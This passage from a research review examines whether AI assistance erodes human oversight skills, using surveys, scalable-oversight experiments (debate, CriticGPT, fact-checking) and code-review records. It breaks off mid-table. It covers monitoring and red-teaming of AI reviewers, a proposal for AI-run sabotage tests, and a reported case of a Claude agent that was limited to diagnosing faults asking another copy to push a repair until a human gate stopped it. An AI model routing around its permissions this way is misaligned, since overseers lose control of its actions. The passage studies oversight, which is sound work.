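Other hiring practices are changing too. The AI company Elicit says in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that its engineers spend most of their day steering agents and that it has redesigned its interviews to match. Cawley (2026), in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, reports that he stopped because Claude is better at them. The manager also told junior engineers that "hunger beats tenure", a more encouraging message than Clark's. Employers can use interviews to find people who are good at checking AI, but someone still has to give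 people the experience they need to become good at it.

### Surveys of clinicians and office workers

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026. 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling.

The survey asked how concerned people were about "deskilling". Scientific American reported these figures as the share of clinicians who worried about losing their own skills, but some clinicians may have been thinking of their colleagues or their profession. The 68% of patients who said they were concerned must have been thinking of their doctors and nurses, since patients have no clinical skills to lose.

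Other surveys give quite different figures. The American Medical Association also surveyed doctors about AI (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* reports that 88% were at least mildly apprehensive about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's medical students and residents. The 70% figure is about skills that trainees may never develop. Diagnostic Imaging summarised another report in which only 39% said they were worried that clinicians would rely too much on AI and lose skills as a result. Counting mild apprehension naturally increases the share of people recorded as worried.

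In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of doctors and nurses were also at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% were both concerned and confident. They could be right about both if AI is weakening other people's skills or will weaken their own later. The survey didn't give respondents any faulty AI answers to judge. Wolters Kluwer sells reference tools that clinicians can use to check AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

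For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also reported putting less effort into gathering information and more into verifying it.

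The link between trust and less thinking could reflect automation bias, or it could be sensible, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought, such as tidying up an email. Also, people who report putting less thought into a task haven't necessarily become less able to think it through.

### How well people judge their own skill

Self-reports are good evidence about what people do and why. A transcript might show that a developer approved a change after 20 seconds, but only the developer can say whether they were in a hurry, trusted the tests or didn't know the language. If several people gave the same explanation, it would be worth investigating.

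People can't reliably report how many errors they miss. A reviewer who used to find 20 of every 25 errors and now finds 15 knows about those 15, but learns of the other ten only if somebody else finds them. If they can no longer recognise a certain kind of fault, they also can't notice that they are overlooking it.

Studies of programmers confirm that people can misjudge how well they work with AI. Yu and Moon cite a 2024 study by Prather and colleagues of novices using generative AI, in which those who struggled often believed they had done better than they had. The Anthropic study cites research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which even experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Neither study asked people to estimate how many errors they could find unaided, but there is no obvious reason they would judge that better. In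 Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with exercise advice, the AI users who felt more competent hadn't learned more than the others.

People who think they have lost skill can also be wrong. An engineer who feels rusty may be slower but about as accurate as before, like the puzzle-solvers in Wu and colleagues' experiment after they had used easily available AI help. The engineers' fears are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's finding about spotting errors, but that finding concerned newly learned material, and most of the engineers who feared losing skills were talking about skills they already had.

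One of Anthropic's engineers said the only skills they had lost were less important ones, such as making charts, and that they could still write critical code very well. They could check their coding by writing some critical code, but to check whether they can still spot a subtle fault in Claude's code, they would need someone else who knows where the fault is.

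## Experiments on people who check AI output or claims with AI's help

Some researchers plant an error, or choose questions that experts have already settled, and ask people to judge an answer, a program or a claim. Some people work alone, while others get help from an AI that criticises the work, argues for a verdict or lays out evidence. The researchers score each verdict against the known answer.

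These experiments can score people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The help improves checking if the pair beats people alone, and the people are adding something if the pair also beats the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues note that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The largest review behind that finding mostly covers experiments that predate today's language models, and those experiments' results varied enormously.

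A reviewer who approves a faulty answer may be deferring to the AI or may be unable to spot the fault. Gan and Gan treat these as separate problems. Researchers can distinguish them by giving the same item to similar people without AI. If those people find the fault, the reviewers had the ability to find it and the AI's advice interfered. If they miss it too, the reviewers probably couldn't have found it, but only an earlier test could show whether they once could.

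### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a design called "sandwiching". It uses an AI that knows more than the participants but less than experts, so researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether the participants got reliable results from it. One group answered difficult exam questions. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chatbot and then another 100 without it.

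| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest of the five in each group, who had outscored the AI without help, because the design needs participants who know less than the AI does. The figures therefore leave out the people most like expert overseers.

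The order of the two halves also matters, because participants had the AI in the first half and worked unaided in the second. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question and reasoned that any learning would raise the unaided scores, making the AI look less useful than it was. But Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who have just lost access to an AI give up sooner, which would lower the unaided scores and make the AI look more useful than it was.

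Participants did learn how the chatbot failed. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and some restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. An expert in oversight would know these things, but the participants still didn't know the subject. Their knowledge of the chatbot's failures also had limits, since the exam answers the group was most confident in were right only 81% of the time.

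The experiment took place during a brief period when such a pair could easily beat the AI. Margondai and colleagues report that leading models have since scored above 90% on the same exam benchmark, which is about the estimated level of experts. So participants like these would now have little to correct.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took on a harder and more realistic task. They trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors hid subtle bugs in the code and recorded what they had changed. Other contractors, typically with five years' experience of Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

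The researchers also gave some contractors a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. On a set of naturally occurring errors, these contractors wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They did remove some of CriticGPT's false alarms and trivial complaints, but still raised more of them than contractors working alone. Part of their advantage over those contractors may therefore have come from flagging problems more readily (a lower criterion) rather than from being better at telling real errors from non-errors (a higher d′).

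Contractors commonly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. There may have been little left to find, or they may have stopped looking. McAleese and colleagues thought unaided contractors did worse than the AI mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. A reviewer who writes too little may still be able to recognise the faults they leave out.

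The team then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. In a separate check, a second contractor working without AI rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly low. The difference suggests that CriticGPT exposed real mistakes, but nobody had planted errors in these answers, so some contractors could have accepted a problem that didn't exist.

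### Evidence helps raters more than verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) looked for where people still do better than AI checkers, which had begun to outscore the people using them. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained raters had already determined whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without it.

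The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This resembles relocation, since people judged only about 15% of the sentences and there were fewer mistakes overall. But the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones.

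They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, with about 70 people in each group. The table compares two of these kinds with having no AI help.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

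(The 45% follows from the other figures, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.)

Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy a lot when they were right and lowered it a lot when they were wrong. The groups came from the same pool and presumably had similar ability, so the fall from 61.5% to about 45% looks like deference to the AI. Many of these raters would probably have judged the sentence correctly without seeing the AI's opinion.

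Offering an extra hour's pay for each accurate hour did not reduce deference to the AI. It did seem to help people working alone. Their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant difference, so some of their mistakes may have come from a lack of effort.

Every kind of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. A company that adopted such a tool to save time might show only the verdict, which would remove the part that helped.

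### Hearing both sides

Another way to discourage deference is to have two AIs argue opposite sides while a person judges. Researchers usually compare this kind of debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate and found that raters were no more accurate with it than when working alone, perhaps because there was so much to read.

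Longer debates have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning the AIs. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

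People gave their own answer first, so these conversations show when they deferred to the adviser. In 140 of them, the person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The person gave up the right answer in about half of these. People switched more often, 75% of the time, when they started out wrong and the adviser was right, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. Some of the right answers they gave up must have been lucky guesses, since every claim was either true or false.

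Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which each person judged only once. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people were still often wrong after hearing both sides.

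Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Even a clear gain would show only that people had learned something about the debate's topic, not that they had become better at checking claims.

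### Noticing a fault and acting on it

People can check claims very well while they have AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't answered a lawsuit, so a reviewer has to check that the claimant's papers meet the legal requirements. It reports that people using an AI assistant made 62% fewer errors on one requirement about the size of a debt and took 24% to 34% less time on individual requirements. Their precision generally improved with no sign that they missed more, which suggests that people judged better with the assistant, rather than just flagging fewer problems.

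*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of people checking AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they had only a long log of the agent's steps. A new screen that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but the accuracy of their final verdicts barely changed.

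A reviewer can also sense that something is wrong without objecting to it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. Given one planted error and one correct rating, an expert would agree less with the error 77% of the time. But the experts clearly disagreed with just 44% of the errors, and with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Counting milder disagreement would have raised both rates.

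The experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Keeping your own rating is sensible when the AI is wrong, so these low rates are not a sign of deference. They do mean an organisation might learn more by asking reviewers how much they doubt each AI rating than by looking only at the final scores.

Deference can also distort the evaluation of the AI itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled text in tasks that call for subjective judgment. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. The model scored much higher when graded against those labels than against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions. An evaluation team that has people approve a model's grades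 could overestimate the accuracy of those grades in the same way.

### When the advice is imperfect

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested how well advice from ChatGPT 3.5 helped 2,159 Americans judge political news. Everyone saw the same 40 headlines, half of them true. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no advice, see ChatGPT's assessments, choose whether to see those assessments, or see fact-checks written by people. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

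ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's advice than among those with no advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

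Human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could seldom confirm. ChatGPT's 90% success rate on false headlines was therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness.

ChatGPT's mistakes also misled people. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was uncertain. Because the researchers had assigned people at random, the advice itself must have caused these changes.

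DeVerna and colleagues measured belief only while the advice was on the screen, so their study can't show whether using ChatGPT made people worse at judging later headlines without it. The model is also several generations old, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Four weeks of checking news with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, came closer to measuring a change in people. They followed 67 adults through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

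| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, before and after the conversation | Up 21 points on average |
| Items judged before using AI, first and last session | Down 7 points, possibly by chance |
| New items judged just after using AI, first and last session | Down 15 points |

The first row shows that the chatbot corrected people's mistakes. The second row is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a month of practice with the AI improved their skill only slightly at best. Even so, 18 of the 67 participants became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them.

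The fall in the last row came almost entirely from fake items. People identified fewer of the fakes but judged real news about as accurately as before, so d′ went down, which could mean lost skill or just tiredness. Rani and colleagues favour short-term dependence or fatigue as at least part of the explanation, because accuracy at the start of each session didn't show a comparable fall, as it should have if people had lost the skill.

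Everyone in the study used the AI, so there is no way to know how much of the decline it caused. The researchers spread 49 news items over the three sessions, and the last ones may have been harder. People also judged six items after the conversation in the later sessions, compared with four in the first. By the third 40-minute session some may simply have been bored. A group that judged the same items on the same schedule without the chatbot would have faced nearly all of these conditions, and the researchers could then have calculated:

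effect of AI use = change in the AI group − change in the no-AI group

Without a no-AI group, the 15-point fall could overstate or understate the harm from AI. If that group had also fallen by 15 points, the estimated effect would be zero. If it had fallen by 5, the effect would be a loss of 10 points, and if it had improved by 5 with practice, a loss of 20. Accuracy before using AI did not improve, which would be a sign of missed skill formation if people would otherwise have improved with practice. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need a no-AI group to separate skill loss from reliance.

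The study also can't show whether people learned to resist bad advice, because the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot had misjudged.

Some conversations may have taught more than others. Guiding questions from the chatbot were weakly correlated with people doing better alone afterwards, but this was one of many correlations the researchers examined. The questions were more strongly correlated with doing well before the conversation, so the chatbot may just have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

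### When raters improve with practice

Gan and Gan point out that experiments on assisted evaluation, including Bowman's, take people's ability as given. Most later experiments do too. They end after measuring how well people check with the AI's help, or comparing them with people who don't have it. They can therefore detect deference, but not how months of assisted checking affect someone's judgment.

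Jain and colleagues ran another round of experiments with raters from the same pool. People working without AI judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second round.

Many people in the pool could have used the AI fact-checker between rounds, so the rise is evidence against the claim that any contact with such a tool weakens judgment. But the researchers didn't compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it. They also reported averages for the pool rather than following individuals, so the average may have risen partly because weaker raters dropped out. Some raters had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks, which may have contributed to the rise.

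Practice may explain much of what had looked like a benefit of the AI's help. In the earlier experiments, overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the difficult sentences went to people who could see the AI's evidence. But some of those people had taken part before, while the comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round, when raters had less practice. In the final round, the same arrangement scored 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it.

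Showing practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, so deferring to it could lower raters' accuracy more as they improved. A company that had tested the tool only on beginners would not have noticed that it made raters less accurate once they had practice.

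## Work records from code review, red-teaming and evaluation

When a programmer proposes a change to a shared program, the company's systems log who reviewed it, what they wrote and when they approved it. These logs show what reviewers did without relying on anyone's memory, and many started before AI tools arrived. They are a good guide to where people still use their judgment, but not to how good that judgment is.

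### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes that 802 of the company's developers proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

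The total number of changes more than tripled, because more developers were active too, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. AI reviewers took on much of the difference. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, and the percentages that He and colleagues report imply roughly this split:

| | Of 100 changes before | Of 310 changes after |
|---|---|---|
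| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it (with or without a person) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes in total than before, because there were more reviewers. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

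An approval without comments doesn't prove the reviewer was careless, because they may have read every line and found nothing to add, especially if an AI had already commented.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a final decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. People wrote about 9% more comments on them but didn't send them back for revision more often. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. The logs record elapsed time, including hours when nobody was reading, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean the reviews were more thorough.

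Company-wide waiting times peaked in 2025 and then fell, but mainly because more changes skipped the queue. Among accepted changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the rise in volume, more than 114 hours at the worst point and still more than 73 hours in 2026.

Other companies seem to have similar queues. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the software vendor Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes, but their review time rose by 91%. At least one company, StrongDM, has decided not to have a queue and instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

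### What a steady revert rate can hide

If reviewers had started letting many more faults through, one would expect the company to have to undo, or "revert", more changes. It didn't. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before, and He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that people were checking as carefully, because the revert rate depends on three quantities:

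share reverted = share faulty × share of faults that reviewers miss × share of missed faults that someone later finds and reverts

A company's revert rate can stay the same while its reviewers miss a larger share of faults. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 30% of the faults, and someone later reverts two-thirds of the missed ones. The company reverts 2% of its changes. If AI writes better code, so that only 6% of changes are faulty, but hurried reviewers miss half of the faults, the company still reverts 2%, provided someone still reverts two-thirds of the missed ones. It would also revert 2% if the code were no better, reviewers missed half of the faults, and people later found and reverted only 40% of those. The last case is worrying because staff who have no time to read new code may also have no time to notice what is wrong with old code.

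Growth also makes the revert rate look lower. Reverts usually come after a delay, so a fast-growing company divides the reverts of last month's changes by this month's larger total of changes. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, while total changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than changes overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but a security hole or a confusing design can take longer than two weeks to cause trouble.

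### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

The company in that study was unusually keen on AI, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

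For most contributors, the share of accepted changes that somebody else reviewed hardly moved. It stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was somewhat lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. Comments per line fell much further. By June 2026 they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI and 46% for the rest.

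The typical regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code. If reviewers write the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line fall to about 35% of their old level. Much of the decline could therefore come from people reviewing as much as before on nearly three times as much code, as the typical reviewer did at the company He and colleagues studied.

Comments per line is a crude measure of attention, because AI may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line, or an AI reviewer may raise the obvious points first. The two groups are also not cleanly separated, because the researchers could detect AI only when it left a trace, such as a signature in the change. By the end they found a trace in 17% of changes, but AI was probably used in more.

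Forty-two accounts each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by the end of the study, or about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume and didn't check whether AI wrote their code, so the result shows only that people reviewed the smallest share of changes from the accounts that submitted the most.

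### Anthropic's code and research

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in November that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code. Some of this involves very little human typing. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) reports that 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes now come from Claude Tag, a version of Claude that staff direct through the chat service Slack.

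Claude's share of research is smaller. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to the company, Claude leads 26% of the work of developing its AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. The 26% also doesn't measure how long people spent supervising, which could be two minutes or two days per task.

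AI is getting better at deciding what to try next in research, a job one might expect researchers to keep. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If researchers now use their judgment to choose experiments rather than to write code, they may not keep that role for long.

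The Claude Code team has said openly that it wants people to review less. Once AI reviewers covered most changes in depth, the team began looking for the least human review time that "doesn't raise reverts or incidents" (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). A program estimates the risk of each change and decides how many people, if any, must approve it. According to a summary by the blogger paddo (2026, *Claude Reviewing Claude*), the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, and the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

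The fall in the revert rate is better news than a flat rate, and it suggests that the combined system of people and AI was working well. But it's risky to use reverts to decide how far to cut human review. Some faults take months to surface, so the team could cut too far before the rate rose. The rate also would not rise if human reviewers lost skill, as long as the AI reviewers kept working.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company uses several review agents with narrow tasks because they "do not share biases and blindspots". paddo objects that all of these agents are Claude. In paddo's own logs, there were 51 occasions when a model from a different developer reviewed a change that Claude had passed, and on 29 of them it found a serious bug. These are one person's records, and people may be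 more likely to seek a second opinion on changes that already worry them. Still, giving copies of a model different tasks seems unlikely to remove all the blind spots they share.

*Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), an article in the trade publication InfoQ, highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. It also mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few people ever understood the whole of a large program, so the lack of a complete picture is less alarming than it sounds. It matters more whether somebody understands each part.

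### What security specialists now do

Clinton's article describes the division of labour in Anthropic's security work in some detail.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rates the security risk of a proposed project | Approve their own projects if the AI rates the risk as low |
| Code review | Checks every change, using several agents | Review regulated or critical code and a sample of the AI's approvals |
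| Testing | Scans working software for faults (the company is still introducing this) | Attack major new products before launch, using outside testers |
| Incidents | Reads the logs, finds the cause, writes the report and sometimes drafts a repair | Control whether the repair goes live |

Security staff used to write coding guidelines that were hard to enforce. They now put these guidelines in files that Claude reads before it writes code, and when an agent discovers a new kind of bug, the relevant file is updated. This fully counts as relocation because the judgment is in a document that people can read and correct.

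Staff also red-team the AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them. This requires people who know what a dangerous change looks like, so it could keep a few specialists very well practised. A new AI reviewer can only make suggestions for a person to approve until staff trust it. Clinton doesn't say how many of the planted changes the AI reviewers catch, or what proportion of automated approvals people check.

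After a model upgrade, a Claude agent that was allowed to diagnose faults but not repair them asked another copy of Claude, which could write code, to push the repair. A human review gate stopped this. Anthropic concluded that it should restrict what agents can reach instead of relying on the instructions it gives them.

In Clinton's figures, the share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, apparently because the company came to trust its AI reviewers' findings, so the rise doesn't show that people reviewed more. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Both could happen in the same firm, which could then truthfully report more thorough review even though its staff commented on a smaller share of changes.

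AI reviewers find bugs that people would miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an old bug in code that a change happened to touch, which a person scanning the change would have had no reason to look for. The reviews cost $15 to $25 per change on average. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which leaves about two-thirds for people or other tools to catch.

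### Red-teaming and evaluating models

Clinton's account is only indirect evidence about people who red-team models, because attacking software is a different job from getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. The two jobs are more alike when the target is the oversight itself. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and others called "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI to subvert the organisation's own research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, to test whether its safeguards detect the attack. The AI would carry out the attack, while people would choose the target and interpret the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal mainly tests automated safeguards and could miss a decline in people's understanding.

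In model evaluation, designing a test has become harder than running it. METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, based on how long a person would take. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours and was near the limit of what METR could measure "without new tasks". Evaluators can't learn much from a test that a model nearly always passes, so somebody has to invent longer tasks, decide what counts as success and establish how long a skilled person would need.

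Experts have done much of this work. For GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test of professional work, people with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals also graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Margondai and colleagues note that the graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, so even very experienced judges didn't give an AI grader a clear standard to copy.

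Specialists also have to check the tests, because running a benchmark and reading the score doesn't reveal flaws in the benchmark itself. Margondai and colleagues cite research that found mistakes in the answer key for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. On a programming benchmark, models could often name the faulty file from the problem description alone. They did so far more often than on unfamiliar programs, which suggests they had memorised parts of the test.

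These examples of experts designing tests are consistent with judgment moving into test design, but they don't show a shift, because people already had to design tests before AI could help with grading. Showing a shift would require knowing how an evaluation team divided its hours between writing tests and reading transcripts, before and after it got an AI grader.

### When one role grows faster than another

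Academic peer review shows why the total number of reviewers can be misleading. Gan and Gan studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, partly because a new rule drew authors into reviewing, so there were at least 25% more reviewers per paper.

The rule didn't cover area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, and their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. Each paper had more reviews, but its area chair had less time to reconcile them. These figures don't measure AI use, and they don't show that decisions got worse.

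An AI company could easily create the same imbalance. AI graders can produce any number of first opinions on a transcript, but if three people settle all the disputed cases, they soon become the bottleneck. Counting reviews, or even reviewers, wouldn't reveal this.

It would help to record what work each person does. In a separate study, Gan sorted 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by how far they involved execution (producing a first version of something) or evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use). Different AI models sorted the tasks in similar ways, so the distinction seems workable. Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation could use the distinction to track which execution and evaluation tasks its staff still do, and what feedback they get.

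The labels would need care when applied to AI oversight. Writing a new test for cheating would probably count as execution because it produces something, though it takes at least as much judgment as grading a transcript. A team that moved its best evaluators from reading transcripts to designing tests might therefore appear to be doing less evaluation.

### Whether judgment has moved or spread thinner

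At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half, each commented on about as many changes as before, and a growing share of changes went through without a person's comment. Human judgment was spread thinner there. If it were moving to fewer, more senior people, we would expect fewer reviewers, each examining cases more closely. This may not be true everywhere, since He and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI-written code puts more of the maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced developers.

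Anthropic's security work looks more like a shift in skills than a loss of them, because staff there write rules for the AI, test its reviewers and inspect a sample of its decisions. However, this evidence comes from the company itself and describes procedures more than results. In the wider economy, Margondai and colleagues find experiments pointing towards people specialising in specifying and checking work, but little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far.

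A single organisation can do both. Sorting changes by risk lets people concentrate on the dangerous ones and ignore the rest, which is sensible if the sorting is right. If it is wrong, a dangerous change may be approved without anyone reviewing it, and the main protection is the sample of approvals that people check afterwards. As with machine tools, it matters a good deal who controls the sorting program.

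None of these records measures ability. A reviewer who approves 40 changes a week without comment may be as good at finding faults as before, or may have lost that skill. Someone who rarely interrupts an AI agent may have understood its work and found nothing wrong, or may not have understood it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how often people intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading AI company publishes measures of how well its staff understand what AI produces.

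Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional case, which they drafted with Claude. Five researchers use AI to build a tool that runs experiments, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. A person has promptly reviewed every change, and all the tests pass. An auditor then asks what happens when an experiment stops early. The team's leader says that the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one ever has.

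## Measurements that would tell skill loss from relocation

A review team that gives each item less attention may have lost skill, never acquired it, stopped concentrating, or passed its hard decisions to somebody else. We would expect people's abilities without AI to differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Veterans' unaided d′ | Newcomers' unaided d′ | Criterion | Organisation's total detection with AI off | Skill at new tasks, such as designing tests |
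|---|---|---|---|---|---|
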